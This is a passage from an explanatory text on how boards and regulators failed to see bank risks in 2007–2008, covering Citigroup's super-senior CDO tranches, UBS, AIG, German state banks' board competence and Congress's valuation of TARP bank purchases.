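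Under rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, an American dealer that sells a swap to a public body must have reason to believe the buyer has a knowledgeable adviser independent of the dealer. Such a rule might have helped Narvik, whose adviser was also selling the notes. It might not have helped the Australian councils, because they bought through a firm that local councils had set up themselves, and that firm trusted the AAA rating enough to buy A$26 million of the notes.

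## What bank boards knew in 2007 and 2008

Unlike small-town mayors, the firms at the center of the financial crisis had experience with complex financial products. Citigroup and UBS built CDOs themselves, and the American insurer AIG had hired a finance professor to model the ones it insured. Yet some of their worst losses came from the part of a CDO that looked safest, the "super-senior" tranche, which would lose money only after the ordinary AAA tranches below it had.

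This tranche seemed almost riskless, so it paid very little and outside investors rarely wanted it. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation by UBS's regulator, the CDO business kept going late in the boom only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep these tranches. Other banks paid AIG to insure theirs.

### Citigroup: $43 billion outside the total

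On November 4, 2007, Citigroup told investors that it had about $55 billion of exposure to American subprime mortgages. Three weeks earlier it had told them $13 billion, a figure that left out about $43 billion of super-senior tranches.

Citigroup held $18 billion of these directly. The other $25 billion came from "liquidity puts". A CDO would fund its super-senior tranche by selling commercial paper, which is debt lasting a few weeks or months, and Citigroup promised to buy the paper if nobody else would. On a $1 billion tranche, the bank collected a fee while investors kept buying, but if they stopped, it had to pay out $1 billion and take on the tranche's risk. In written answers in 2010, Citigroup's lawyers told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis, that the oldest of these arrangements dated from July 2003.

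Citigroup told the SEC about the tranches before Charles Prince, the bank's chairman and chief executive, learned of them. In a June 2007 presentation to the SEC, the bank mentioned the liquidity puts and listed $14.6 billion in directly held tranches. It explained that the rating agencies thought a default extremely unlikely, "so this exposure is not aggregated in our totals." Prince did not recall seeing the presentation at the time.

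In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince remembered learning of the super-senior tranches in mid-September, at a regular meeting of senior managers, and of the liquidity puts about a week later. His e-mails suggest he knew of the tranches slightly earlier. On September 9 he wrote to Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, about a "good first meeting" with Thomas Maheras, co-head of the investment bank. Rubin replied that Maheras had reportedly given no clear answer on the super-senior tranches, and asked whether that wasn't "deeply troubling". Both men therefore knew of the tranches by September 9. Rubin later testified that he learned of the bank's huge CDO positions only that fall, according to Mother Jones' *Citi’s Fallen Gurus Repent*. His e-mail gives no figure, so he could have known of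 the tranches without knowing how large the positions were.

The other directors heard later. Prince warned them in a letter of August 15 that the credit markets were probably worse than they had read, but described the bank's subprime exposure as fairly limited. He thought the board first discussed the super-senior tranches around the second week of October.

On October 15 a presentation to the board's audit and risk committee gave the investment bank's "total subprime exposure" as $13 billion and separately listed $16 billion of super-senior tranches and $27 billion of liquidity and similar puts. The three figures add up to $56 billion, but because the first was labeled "total", directors had no reason to add the others. Investors received only the $13 billion figure that day. Prince said this was because people at the bank saw the super-senior tranches as fundamentally different from the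 mortgage holdings that were already losing money.

The bank's calculations had left out the risk well before anyone prepared slides for directors. Murray Barnes, a senior risk manager, described three stress tests to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. One applied the market moves of past three-month periods, going back to the late 1990s, to the bank's current holdings. Another assumed that the worst move in each market happened at the same time. Both showed no loss on the super-senior tranches, which had recorded no losses in the years the data covered. In the third test, risk managers could use their own judgment to imagine a three-in-10,000 disaster, and they assumed that the extra yield investors demanded on the tranches would rise by at most half.

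The extra yield was so small that raising it by half made little difference. If it was 0.2 percentage points and the tranches had five years to run, the test would have shown a loss of about 0.5%, or $215 million on $43 billion.

Citigroup valued the tranches at or near full price by comparing them with newly issued tranches that had the same rating. Barnes (2010) testified that the traders set these values and that a finance department, not the risk department, checked them. By September 2007 the bank had no new tranches to compare them with, so it built its own model, which at first produced a very modest markdown.

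The loss estimate stayed small even after the directors knew the size of the position. Until the last weekend of October, Prince expected to lose a few hundred million dollars. Then the chief financial officer phoned him and said the loss would be about $8 billion. Prince offered his resignation that Monday. The bank announced an estimate of $8 billion to $11 billion on November 4 and a further $18.1 billion write-down in January, according to *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009), a ruling on a suit against the directors.

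Citigroup's board was therefore not told for most of 2007, and then saw a misleading total. In February 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, wrote to Citigroup that its board "had no effective oversight role", according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2011). That criticism seems fair, although Prince pointed out that regulators, who had staff inside the bank, had also missed the danger.

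Citigroup already had one of the usual remedies in place. When Prince became chief executive in 2003, he made the risk department independent of the traders and had its head report directly to him. This direct access did little good because the department's own tests showed no loss.

### UBS: thin hedges and a value at risk of zero

UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches before the crisis. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on what had gone wrong. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, this was a summary of a longer report that the bank's general counsel and internal auditors had prepared with outside law firms and accountants. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's conclusions.

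UBS's risk reports left the tranches out for two reasons. The bank's model treated them as adding nothing to value at risk because they were rated AAA. Senior managers also saw only net positions, which excluded anything the bank counted as hedged, even though one common type of hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.

Suppose UBS held a $1 billion tranche hedged against the first 3% of losses. If the tranche lost 20%, or $200 million, the hedge would pay $30 million and UBS would lose $170 million. A useful report would have shown the unprotected $970 million, but UBS's reports showed none of it. Most of the businesses involved also had no limit on the face value of such holdings.

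UBS eventually wrote down its super-senior tranches by $21.7 billion, about half of its write-downs on American debt through mid-2008. Hedges with 4% protection would have paid at most $2 billion, even if they had covered the entire $50 billion.

The UBS board set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank but was conservative about the risks it could see, and the bank repeatedly turned down requests to lend more to heavily indebted companies. This combination may have made the problem worse, because traders who had to earn more without appearing to take more risk had a strong reason to buy AAA tranches. UBS also funded all its businesses on the same cheap terms, so a trader could profit from a very small yield if the position was large enough.

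UBS did get one good warning. In the first half of 2007 it closed Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business that had lost money on subprime securities. When a senior risk committee reviewed those losses, the internal auditors pointed out that the lower tranches of a CDO could disappear very quickly, leaving the AAA tranches exposed. The committee asked whether the investment bank was running similar risks. It got an answer only after the crisis had begun, and by then the CDO desk had added more super-senior tranches.

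The regulator found that UBS did not know the extent of its exposure until the beginning of August 2007. The main failure was a misleading measure, and a smaller one was the committee's delay in acting on a warning. The regulator concluded that the bank had broken its legal duty of proper business conduct. It also concluded that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold, though it had some interest in saying this because it had missed the danger itself.

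### AIG: a model of defaults and a contract about prices

AIG insured super-senior tranches by selling credit default swaps through a unit called AIG Financial Products. A credit default swap is a derivative whose seller collects a regular fee and promises to cover the loss if a debt defaults. By the end of 2007 AIG had insured about $78 billion of CDO tranches this way.

AIG used a model designed by the finance professor Gary Gorton. It estimated whether enough borrowers could default for the losses to reach an insured tranche, and found that this would almost never happen. But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the market price of a tranche fell far enough, or if the agencies cut AIG's own credit rating, even if nobody had missed a payment. If a $1 billion tranche fell to 70 cents on the dollar, the buyer could demand roughly $300 million. Even if the model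 was right that AIG would eventually lose nothing, AIG would have to find the cash at once. Gorton's model did not cover these demands, and AIG had not asked him to assess them.

The people running the AIG unit were wary of subprime mortgages, and in early 2006 they began to cut back on insuring subprime CDOs while many banks were still expanding. Gorton told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it "just seemed kind of odd" to see securities firms keep the risk after what AIG had concluded. But AIG kept the contracts it had already sold.

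Goldman Sachs made the first large demand for collateral, $1.8 billion, in July 2007. AIG's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief risk officer all told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they had not known about the collateral terms until the demands began. So they had been told that the $78 billion carried a default risk close to zero, but not that the collateral terms could make AIG run out of cash.

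AIG's overseers had not been told about the risks of its swaps, which helps explain the company's position in July 2007. Over the next 14 months they were told, but they did too little. Demands for collateral kept growing, and by early 2008 AIG's auditors had found a serious weakness in how it valued the swaps. AIG raised about $20 billion of new capital in May 2008, which was not enough. A cut in its credit rating that September set off further demands, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent its collapse.

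AIG's regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, which supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. Its examiners knew about the swaps but considered them low-risk and missed the importance of the collateral terms. John Reich, who ran the agency, said that in September 2008 he still had "no clue" how large the liability was. Among the three firms, this is the clearest case of an overseer who had heard about a risk but could not judge it.

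### The Senior Supervisors Group comparison

Some large firms had less trouble than others. In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, financial regulators from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, compared how big banks and securities firms had done up to the end of 2007.

At the firms that did better, managers shared information across departments early. One firm that spotted the danger in mid-2006 had up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still affordable. The better firms also judged complex securities themselves instead of relying on ratings, and some sold a small part of a holding to find out what it would fetch. The better firms charged each business for the cash it might need in a crisis, including cash to honor promises like Citigroup's liquidity puts. Their managers looked at several measures of risk, including the size of positions before hedges, and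 changed the assumptions behind those measures when markets changed.

These habits don't require an unusually good model. UBS lacked most of them, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission said its own investigation confirmed the group's views on the causes of the losses.

The comparison has limits. The regulators already knew which firms had lost money when they judged each firm's practices. They also did not name the firms in the published study. With so few firms, some of the difference was probably luck. The ranking was also provisional, since Bear Stearns needed emergency funding about a week after the study appeared.

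### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

In December 2006, Goldman Sachs's mortgage business lost money on about ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called traders and risk managers to a meeting to go through the positions. They looked at the models and discussed how the market felt to the traders. The traders expected it to get worse before it got better, so the firm reduced its risk by selling mortgage holdings and buying protection. It later made money as the market fell.

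If gains and losses were equally likely each day, the chance of losses on ten given days in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. A firm with 50 trading desks would see around six such runs a year by chance. The streak was therefore weak evidence of a problem, but finding a problem early is worth holding six meetings a year.

Banks can get a clearer warning by comparing each day's profit or loss with what their risk reports imply. If a report shows that a desk would lose $2 million from a one-point fall in a mortgage index, a half-point fall should cost it $1 million. If the desk loses $5 million instead, $4 million is unexplained. The position may be larger than reported, the valuations may be wrong, or prices may be moving in a way the model leaves out. A manager can stop the desk from buying more before finding out the cause.

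Prince received the investment bank's results every day too. On August 2, 2007, its fixed-income markets business lost $66 million, $100 million worse than forecast. The chief operating officer compared the report to "water torture". But the super-senior tranches contributed nothing to such losses, because Citigroup was still carrying them at full price. Daily results can reveal a hidden risk only if someone values the positions honestly. Goldman valued its positions strictly, and its lower valuations were one reason it demanded so much collateral from AIG.

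Goldman's response protected Goldman. For every holding it sold, somebody else took on the risk, as the buyers of its Hudson CDO did.

### Whether the boards could have understood

Prince said that even if a manager had told him sooner about "$40 billion of triple A rated, zero risk paper" on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it would not have caught his attention. He thought he would have sounded like a lunatic if he had ordered a sale in early 2007 for fear of the worst housing crash since the Depression. Maheras, who knew far more about the tranches, insisted until he left in October that the bank would never lose a penny on them.

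Prince was right that nobody could have calculated the loss reliably. The chance of a national fall in house prices and the price frightened investors would pay for a super-senior tranche were both matters of judgment. His staff had told him that house prices would have to fall 30% nationwide before the bank had problems. Citigroup announced its first huge loss when house prices had fallen by less than 10%, because the market value of the tranches dropped long before most of the defaults came.

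But a director who knew the full exposure could have seen that the position was dangerous without knowing the probability of a loss. Citigroup was earning about $5 billion a quarter. A loss of one fifth on $55 billion would be $11 billion, more than two quarters' profit. The range of losses the bank announced in November went up to the same figure. The size of UBS's unhedged holdings and the wording of AIG's collateral clauses were also facts that somebody in each firm knew.

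George David, a Citigroup director who ran the manufacturer United Technologies, came close to the right question in an e-mail on September 26. He asked how the bank's models had missed the market's upheaval, and whether they were "too specific to individual businesses" to catch a rare event that hit everything at once. Prince later said the question was perfectly appropriate but didn't apply, because the losses came from one small business. He seems to have dismissed it too quickly, since the committee's own presentation split the exposure into three figures, and the CDO desk's new head had told him that the bank ran structured credit in separate "silos" until June 2006. Prince could not remember what answer David got.

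Even if Citigroup had known earlier, it could not have got rid of all the risk. The bank had trouble finding firms able to insure such large positions, and from August 2007 hardly anyone would buy any part of a CDO. But it could have stopped adding to its holdings. Of the 30 super-senior tranches it held directly in November 2007, 11 dated from that year, the last from August 2.

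## Germany's state banks and whether expert boards do better

Many people concluded from the crisis that banks need directors who understand finance, although Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars with a former Treasury secretary on its board. Germany is a good place to test the idea, because its private and state-owned banks competed in the same market with very different supervisory boards. More than a third of the owners' representatives at the large private banks had worked in a bank, compared with one in seven at the large state-owned banks, where almost half were politicians or senior officials.

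### The Landesbanken and their guarantees

Most of these state-owned banks were Landesbanken, which belong to one or more of Germany's federal states, usually together with local savings banks. The states founded them to finance regional development and to act as central banks for the savings banks. The owners appoint the supervisory board, so seats went to state premiers, ministers and mayors. That was reasonable for a development bank, because voters could hold the politicians to account for its use of public money, but it became less so as the Landesbanken grew into international lenders that competed with Deutsche Bank.

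Germany's state banks performed poorly well before 2007. The main study of their boards, *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009), cites an IMF calculation that public owners had to put in almost €9 billion of new capital between 1991 and 2005. WestLB, the state bank of North Rhine-Westphalia, lost almost €4 billion in 2003.

The owners also guaranteed the banks' debts, so a Landesbank could borrow almost as cheaply as a German state. EU competition law forced an end to the guarantee in 2001, but debts that a bank took on before July 2005 kept it if they fell due by 2015. The Landesbanken therefore had four more years of cheap borrowing, and by one common account, several borrowed far more than they could lend to customers at home. American mortgage securities were an easy use for the rest. A bank that borrows €10 billion at 3.5% and buys AAA tranches yielding 3.8%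 earns €30 million a year without finding new customers.

Hau and Thum doubt this account because state-owned banks had lower leverage than private ones in 2006 and 2007, averaging 40 compared with 60. This is weak evidence because three specialized private lenders with leverage above 120 pull up the private average. The medians are much closer, at 37 for state-owned banks and 44 for private ones. Balance-sheet leverage also leaves out off-balance-sheet exposures, which is where Sachsen LB, the Landesbank of Saxony, ran into trouble.

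### Sachsen LB's Irish vehicles

A Sachsen LB subsidiary in Dublin ran separate companies that bought long-term securities, mostly rated AAA, and paid for them by selling commercial paper. Sachsen LB had promised to lend to the largest, Ormond Quay, if investors stopped buying the paper, much as Citigroup had done with its liquidity puts. Investors stopped buying in August 2007, and Ormond Quay needed a credit line of €17.3 billion.

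Sachsen LB had total assets of €62 billion and equity of about €1.4 billion. The credit line was twelve times its equity, so a loss of little more than 8% on €17.3 billion of securities would have wiped the bank out. It could not raise the cash, so other public banks provided it, and before the end of the month the Landesbank of Baden-Württemberg had agreed to buy Sachsen LB. Hau and Thum put its losses through September 2008 at €1.8 billion, or 127% of its equity. Saxony's support came to €2.73 billion, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Lessons from Germany's banking crisis*, or about €650 per resident.

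### 593 biographies

Hau and Thum looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks, 16 of them private and 13 state-owned. They scored each person on 14 yes-or-no criteria, with one point for every yes. Three criteria concern education: a degree in business or economics, an MBA and a doctorate. Six concern finance, such as having worked in a bank, and five concern management, such as having held a top finance job. The criteria overlap, so someone who traded bonds in New York in 1995 gets at least four of the six finance points for that one job.

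German law reserves a third to a half of the seats for employees' representatives. Among the owners' representatives, the two groups of banks differed most in experience of financial markets:

| Owners' representatives who | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| had worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| had worked in American financial markets | 21% | 3% |
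| had a degree in business or economics | 27% | 20% |
| were politicians or senior officials | 6% | 48% |

The state-owned banks also lost more. The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, found that the Landesbanken had 21% of the country's banking assets but 43% of the write-downs up to May 2008. That comparison is a little unfair, because the rest of the sector includes savings banks and small cooperatives that mostly stayed in their own regions. Hau and Thum compared only large banks, using losses up to September 2008. Losses at state-owned banks were about three times as large as at private ones relative to total assets, and a little over twice as large relative to core capital.

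The average also depends heavily on one bank, IKB, which lent to medium-sized companies and lost 10% of its assets. Hau and Thum count it as state-owned because a state bank was its largest shareholder, though that bank held only 38% of the shares before the rescue. Counting IKB as private reverses the result, with average losses of 1.1% of assets at private banks and 0.9% at state-owned ones. The median loss, which a single bank affects much less, is still nearly twice as high at state-owned banks. These banks probably did do worse, but the "three times" figure is uncertain.

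Banks whose boards had more experience in finance lost less. Those with boards one standard deviation above the average on the finance criteria had losses about 37% lower relative to assets. (Hau and Thum give 46%, but they read a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) The finance score explained only about 15% of the variation in losses. With usable figures for just 25 banks, Hau and Thum could not tell which of the six criteria mattered. Scores for education and management had no clear connection with losses. The politicians were slightly more likely than other owners' representatives to have a degree in business or economics, but only 3% of them had worked in financial markets.

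The Landesbanken therefore look mainly like a case of overseers who heard about a risk but could not judge it. But biographies can't show what anyone told the board, and the AAA ratings would have misled many experts too. At Sachsen LB, comparing Ormond Quay's size with the bank's own money only required dividing one figure by the other. The board members either never got both figures or did not compare them.

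### Whether the politicians caused the losses

Weak boards and large losses could also go together because a chief executive who wants to take big risks may try to fill the board with people who won't ask questions. The chief executive's wish to take risks would then explain both the weak board and the losses. Hau and Thum try to rule this out with instruments, which are variables that affect the board's expertise, that the chief executive can't control, and that affect losses only through expertise. Their two instruments are the share of political appointees on the board and state ownership itself.

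Hau and Thum first predict each board's finance score from the two instruments and the bank's size, ignoring who actually sits on it. This removes the effect on the score of any ignorant members the chief executive handpicked. They then compare the predicted scores with the banks' losses. Higher predicted scores went with lower losses, and the estimated effect was about twice as large as in the simple comparison, although the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

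This deals with chief executives who choose their own supervisors, but not with the other ways state ownership might lead to losses. The state-owned banks had cheap guaranteed money to invest. They earned about €40,000 of operating profit per employee between 1998 and 2006, against €200,000 at private banks, so their managers had more reason to chase a slightly higher yield. Their managers may also have expected a rescue. Any of these could have caused heavy losses even if the politicians on their boards had been excellent supervisors.

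Hau and Thum reply that the low profits may themselves be the result of weak boards that picked weak managers. They also argue that politicians on a board should favor local borrowers and safe jobs, which ought to have kept the bank away from American mortgages. Low pay can't explain much either, because executives at state-owned banks earned only about 10% less than those at private banks of the same size. These are fair points, but they don't remove the problem of the cheap money. The instruments are also weak. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well they predict the score, is between 3 and 4, and statisticians usually want it above 10. Comparing only state-owned banks would be more convincing, but just twelve have usable figures, which is too few.

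### The competence rule of 2009

Germany changed its banking law while the losses were still coming in. Since 2009, the law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and experience to monitor the managers, and the financial regulator, BaFin, can object to candidates. INSEAD Knowledge reports that BaFin began by checking more than 3,000 résumés. Members who knew too little about finance were to take executive courses, and only those who refused risked a sanction. The law exempted anyone appointed before September 2009. Courses seem a doubtful substitute for experience, since degrees had shown no connection with losses. But a course on the bank's own business might help more than a degree from decades earlier.

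Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, scored the boards again for 2023. Five of the 29 banks had closed and seven had merged with others in the sample, leaving 17, most of which scored slightly higher than in 2008. Public banks still scored far lower than private ones on finance and management experience, and banks that had ranked low on financial experience in 2008 generally still did.

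BaFin has rejected very few candidates since 2010. Hau and colleagues blame a legal standard too vague to support a refusal. Politics probably also plays a part, because BaFin would have to tell a state government that its finance minister was unfit to supervise the state's bank. A board can also satisfy a rule that applies to the board "as a whole" by adding one or two experts without changing its other members.

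Hau and colleagues want regulators to measure and publish board competence, and they cite the fall of Credit Suisse in 2023 as a further warning. They list later studies from other countries, most of which link expertise to better results. In one study of 72 banks in 17 European countries, those with experienced boards had fewer bailouts and higher share returns. But the list omits some of the most important contrary evidence.

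### Experts who took more risk

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found almost the opposite in the United States. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.

An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), covers savings and investment banks as well as commercial ones, all with more than $1 billion of assets. The banks' shares fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008, and by about a further 5% where the proportion of financial experts on the board was one standard deviation higher. This difference disappears across all the banks after an adjustment for property lending and mortgage securities, but it remains among the larger half. The larger banks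 with more experts had less capital to absorb losses, but they had not lent more against property.

Directors who understand risk may choose more of it partly because they answer to shareholders, who don't bear all the losses of a leveraged bank. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $5 from shareholders and $95 of borrowed money. A safe plan earns $1 for certain. A risky plan has equal chances of gaining $8 and losing $10, so it loses $1 on average. The safe plan leaves the shareholders with $6, while the risky plan leaves them with either $13 or nothing, an average of $6.50, because depositors or the government bear half of the $10 loss. A director who understands this and serves the shareholders will prefer the risky plan.

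A study of large banks around the world fits this explanation. In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis and had not been less risky before it. They measured whose interests a board serves, not what its members know. Stulz (2012) adds in lecture slides that there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

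Shareholders' incentives can't fully explain this, however. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. A cooperative bank's owners are mostly its customers and have one vote each, so they have much less reason to gamble than shareholders do. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

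The American evidence also has weaknesses. Minton and colleagues count accountants and finance professors as experts, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. Banks that already wanted more risk may also have recruited directors who were comfortable with it. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

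The two countries' results may differ because much of the German result reflects the difference between state and private ownership. Almost all the American banks had private shareholders, and those with more expertise on their boards were not safer. It is less likely that a first expert helps an ignorant board but adding several more does harm, because Minton and colleagues got similar results when they asked only whether a bank had any expert at all.

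### Risk officers with rank and pay

A bank can also place its experts below the board, in a risk department. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power such departments had at 72 American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. Their index combines six items:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that officer is an executive
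- whether the officer is among the five highest-paid people
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance
- whether the committee meets more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli then looked at the average fall in each bank's share price on the worst 5% of days in a year, which was 4.7% across all banks and years. Banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, when a bank's own score rose by one standard deviation, its average fall tended to be about 13% smaller, for example 4.1% instead of 4.7%. That reduction is useful, but a bank could easily achieve it and still fail.

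Appointing a chief risk officer is not enough. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, but over the whole period the officer was among the bank's five highest-paid people only about a fifth of the time. Even an independent risk department is little help if its tests miss the danger, as Citigroup's did.

Cautious banks may appoint strong risk officers and also avoid dangerous investments, without the one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 crisis, when LTCM failed, had weaker controls than others in the following years and did not strengthen them any faster. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, and strong risk officers are still linked to lower risk. But the comparison can't remove the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive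 wants both less risk and a stronger risk officer.

Banks with more financial experts on the board tended to have weaker risk departments. Perhaps the directors thought they could do the checking themselves. If so, this may partly explain why expert boards did badly in America, since a director who attends a few meetings a year can't replace a department that sees the positions every day.

### What to ask of elected overseers

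Expertise helps a board understand risks, but whether the board then takes less risk seems to depend on who bears the losses and whether someone inside the organization has the standing to object. Unlike a bank, a public fund that doesn't borrow has no lenders to absorb part of a loss, so an expert on its board has no reason to prefer the risky plan in the example above. The states that owned the Landesbanken had guaranteed much of their debt and stood to bear most of the losses, which is a reason to think that experts loyal to the taxpayer would have helped there. But politicians face a similar temptation to take risks, because the gains can come before an election and the losses after it, as the French mayors' loans showed.

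Nobody can require voters to elect people who have worked on a trading floor, and BaFin's record suggests that even appointed politicians are hard to reject. Asking politicians to choose good managers is more realistic. Hau and Thum think much of the benefit of expertise may come from this choice, since supervisory boards seldom examine the investment strategy itself. A legislature can also appoint a separate body to do the supervising, as Norway's parliament does for the central bank that manages its oil fund. It can also require a risk officer with senior rank and pay who reports directly to the overseers.

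Elected overseers can also decide how much risk they are willing to accept. Gontarek and Belghitar's *Risk governance* (2018) found that American banks whose boards did this formally had lower tail risk and better performance, though such banks may have been more careful to begin with. At Sachsen LB, it might have been enough to forbid the bank from promising any vehicle more money than the bank itself had. Saxony's politicians could have written that rule without financial experience, but they would have needed someone independent of the managers to check that the bank followed it.

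## How Congress investigated the crisis and the rescue, 2008 to 2011

In October 2008 Congress authorized the US Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Members expected Treasury to buy mortgage securities from banks. Less than two weeks later, Treasury announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead, and by late January 2009 it had invested in 317 of them under its main program. Congress was now overseeing investments that few of its members could value, and the officials who managed them said they were worth what Treasury had paid.

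In the TARP law, Congress set up the Congressional Oversight Panel and the Special Inspector General for TARP (SIGTARP) to check how Treasury used the money. In May 2009, it created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain what had caused the crisis.

| | Oversight Panel | SIGTARP | Inquiry Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review Treasury's use of TARP and the state of financial regulation | Audit TARP and investigate related crimes | Explain the causes of the crisis |
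| Members | Five: Democratic leaders in Congress chose three, Republican leaders two | One inspector general, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | Ten: Democratic leaders chose six, Republican leaders four |
| Budget | $10.7 million in total | $50 million to start with, then yearly funding | $9.8 million in total |
| Staff | 46 people over its life, plus interns and staff on loan | Criminal investigators, auditors and lawyers | Investigators, researchers and lawyers |
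| Power to get evidence | Hearings and requests for official data, but no subpoenas | Subpoenas for documents, criminal investigations | Subpoenas for witnesses and documents, access to confidential agency records |
| Working life | November 2008 to April 2011 | 2008 to 2024 | 2009 to February 2011 |
| Main output | 30 reports and 26 hearings | Audits, and investigations that led to the prosecution of 476 people | One report with two dissents, and a public archive |

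The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) paid its costs from TARP funds, spending about $24 for every $1 million that Treasury eventually paid out. Its first members were a law professor (Elizabeth Warren, who chaired it), a trade union lawyer, New York's banking superintendent, a congressman and an outgoing senator. None of them specialized in valuing securities, so they hired people who did.

### An independent price for the bank shares

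Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had told the public that TARP was "an investment, not an expenditure". In December 2008 Treasury assured the Congressional Oversight Panel that the shares it had bought were worth "at or near par", or about $100 for every $100 it had spent. That month the Panel appointed two finance professors and a former deputy comptroller of New York City as advisers. The Panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009) explains that the advisers wrote the terms of a study, considered five firms and recommended the valuation firm Duff & Phelps. They asked the firm to estimate what an investor with only public information would have paid for Treasury's ten largest purchases just after Treasury announced them.

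Treasury had mostly bought preferred shares. These pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, but they rank behind lenders if the bank fails. Under the standard terms, the bank paid a dividend of 5% for five years and 9% after that, and could buy the shares back at face value. Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. The warrants were usually worth far less than the preferred shares.

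Duff & Phelps's main method was to work out what the future payments were worth, using the return that investors were demanding on similar securities from the same bank. A simplified version for $100 of preferred shares is:

Value = 5/(1 + y) + 5/(1 + y)² + … + 5/(1 + y)⁵ + F/(1 + y)⁵

Here y is the yearly return investors demand, and F is the value of the shares after five years. F equals 9 ÷ y, the value of $9 a year forever, but it can't exceed $100, because a bank that can raise money for less than 9% will buy the shares back. Treasury paid $100 for shares worth $88 at a strong bank, where y is 8%, and $61 at a weak bank, where y is 12%.

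The firm then added the value of the warrants. It deducted 5% to 10% from the preferred shares and up to 20% from the warrants because such large holdings are costly to sell. It checked its results with two other models. One estimated each bank's risk of default from credit default swap prices. The other simulated thousands of possible futures for the bank's assets and stopped the dividends whenever the bank failed. Warren (2009) told a House subcommittee that all the models showed that Treasury had overpaid, with little variation between them.

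| Purchases | Paid | Estimated value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight large banks in the program for healthy banks | $124.2 billion | $96.9 billion | 22% |
| 311 other purchases in that program | $70.0 billion | $54.6 billion | 22% (assumed) |
| AIG | $40.0 billion | $14.8 billion | 63% |
| Citigroup, second purchase | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 50% |
| Total | $254.2 billion | $176.2 billion | 31% |

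The headline shortfall of $78 billion is partly a guess, because Duff & Phelps did not value the 311 other purchases. The advisers assumed that these were as overpriced as the eight big ones. The figures for the ten deals that Duff & Phelps did value are firmer. Treasury paid $184 billion for securities worth between $112 billion and $132 billion, so it overpaid by at least $53 billion.

Private investors had gotten more for their money from the same banks a few weeks earlier. For each $100 invested, Warren Buffett's company got securities worth $110 from Goldman Sachs, while Treasury got $75 worth. Mitsubishi got $91 worth from Morgan Stanley, and Treasury got $58 worth. Duff & Phelps warned against using the private deals as a benchmark, partly because Buffett's reputation may have helped him get a discount.

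### Treasury's reply, and the later profit

Treasury had reasons for paying too much. It offered every bank the same terms so that healthy banks would join and joining would not mark a bank as weak. It also argued that the failure of a large bank could destroy far more wealth than the subsidy cost. Neel Kashkari, who ran TARP, had said in December that "we're not day traders" and that taxpayers would earn a return over time, as 6abc reported.

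Kashkari's point weakens one part of the valuation, the deduction for the cost of selling such large holdings, which matters less to an owner who can wait. That deduction accounted for about a fifth of the shortfall. Without it, the ten deals would still have fallen about $50 billion short. Treasury's other arguments are reasons to give banks a subsidy, and the Panel accepted that they might be good ones. It objected that Treasury had not told the public there was a subsidy, or why weak banks got more of it. Congress had seen a misleading measure, which is one of the four failures of oversight, and the Panel supplied a better one.

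The banks later repaid most of the money. Timothy G. Massad, who had written the legal analysis that accompanied the valuation, was running TARP by 2011. In *Acting Assistant Secretary Timothy G. Massad Written Testimony Before the Congressional Oversight Panel* (2011), he reported that Treasury had put $245 billion into banks, had already received $243 billion, and expected a profit of about $20 billion. The whole program, which also supported carmakers, AIG and homeowners, cost $31 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2024).

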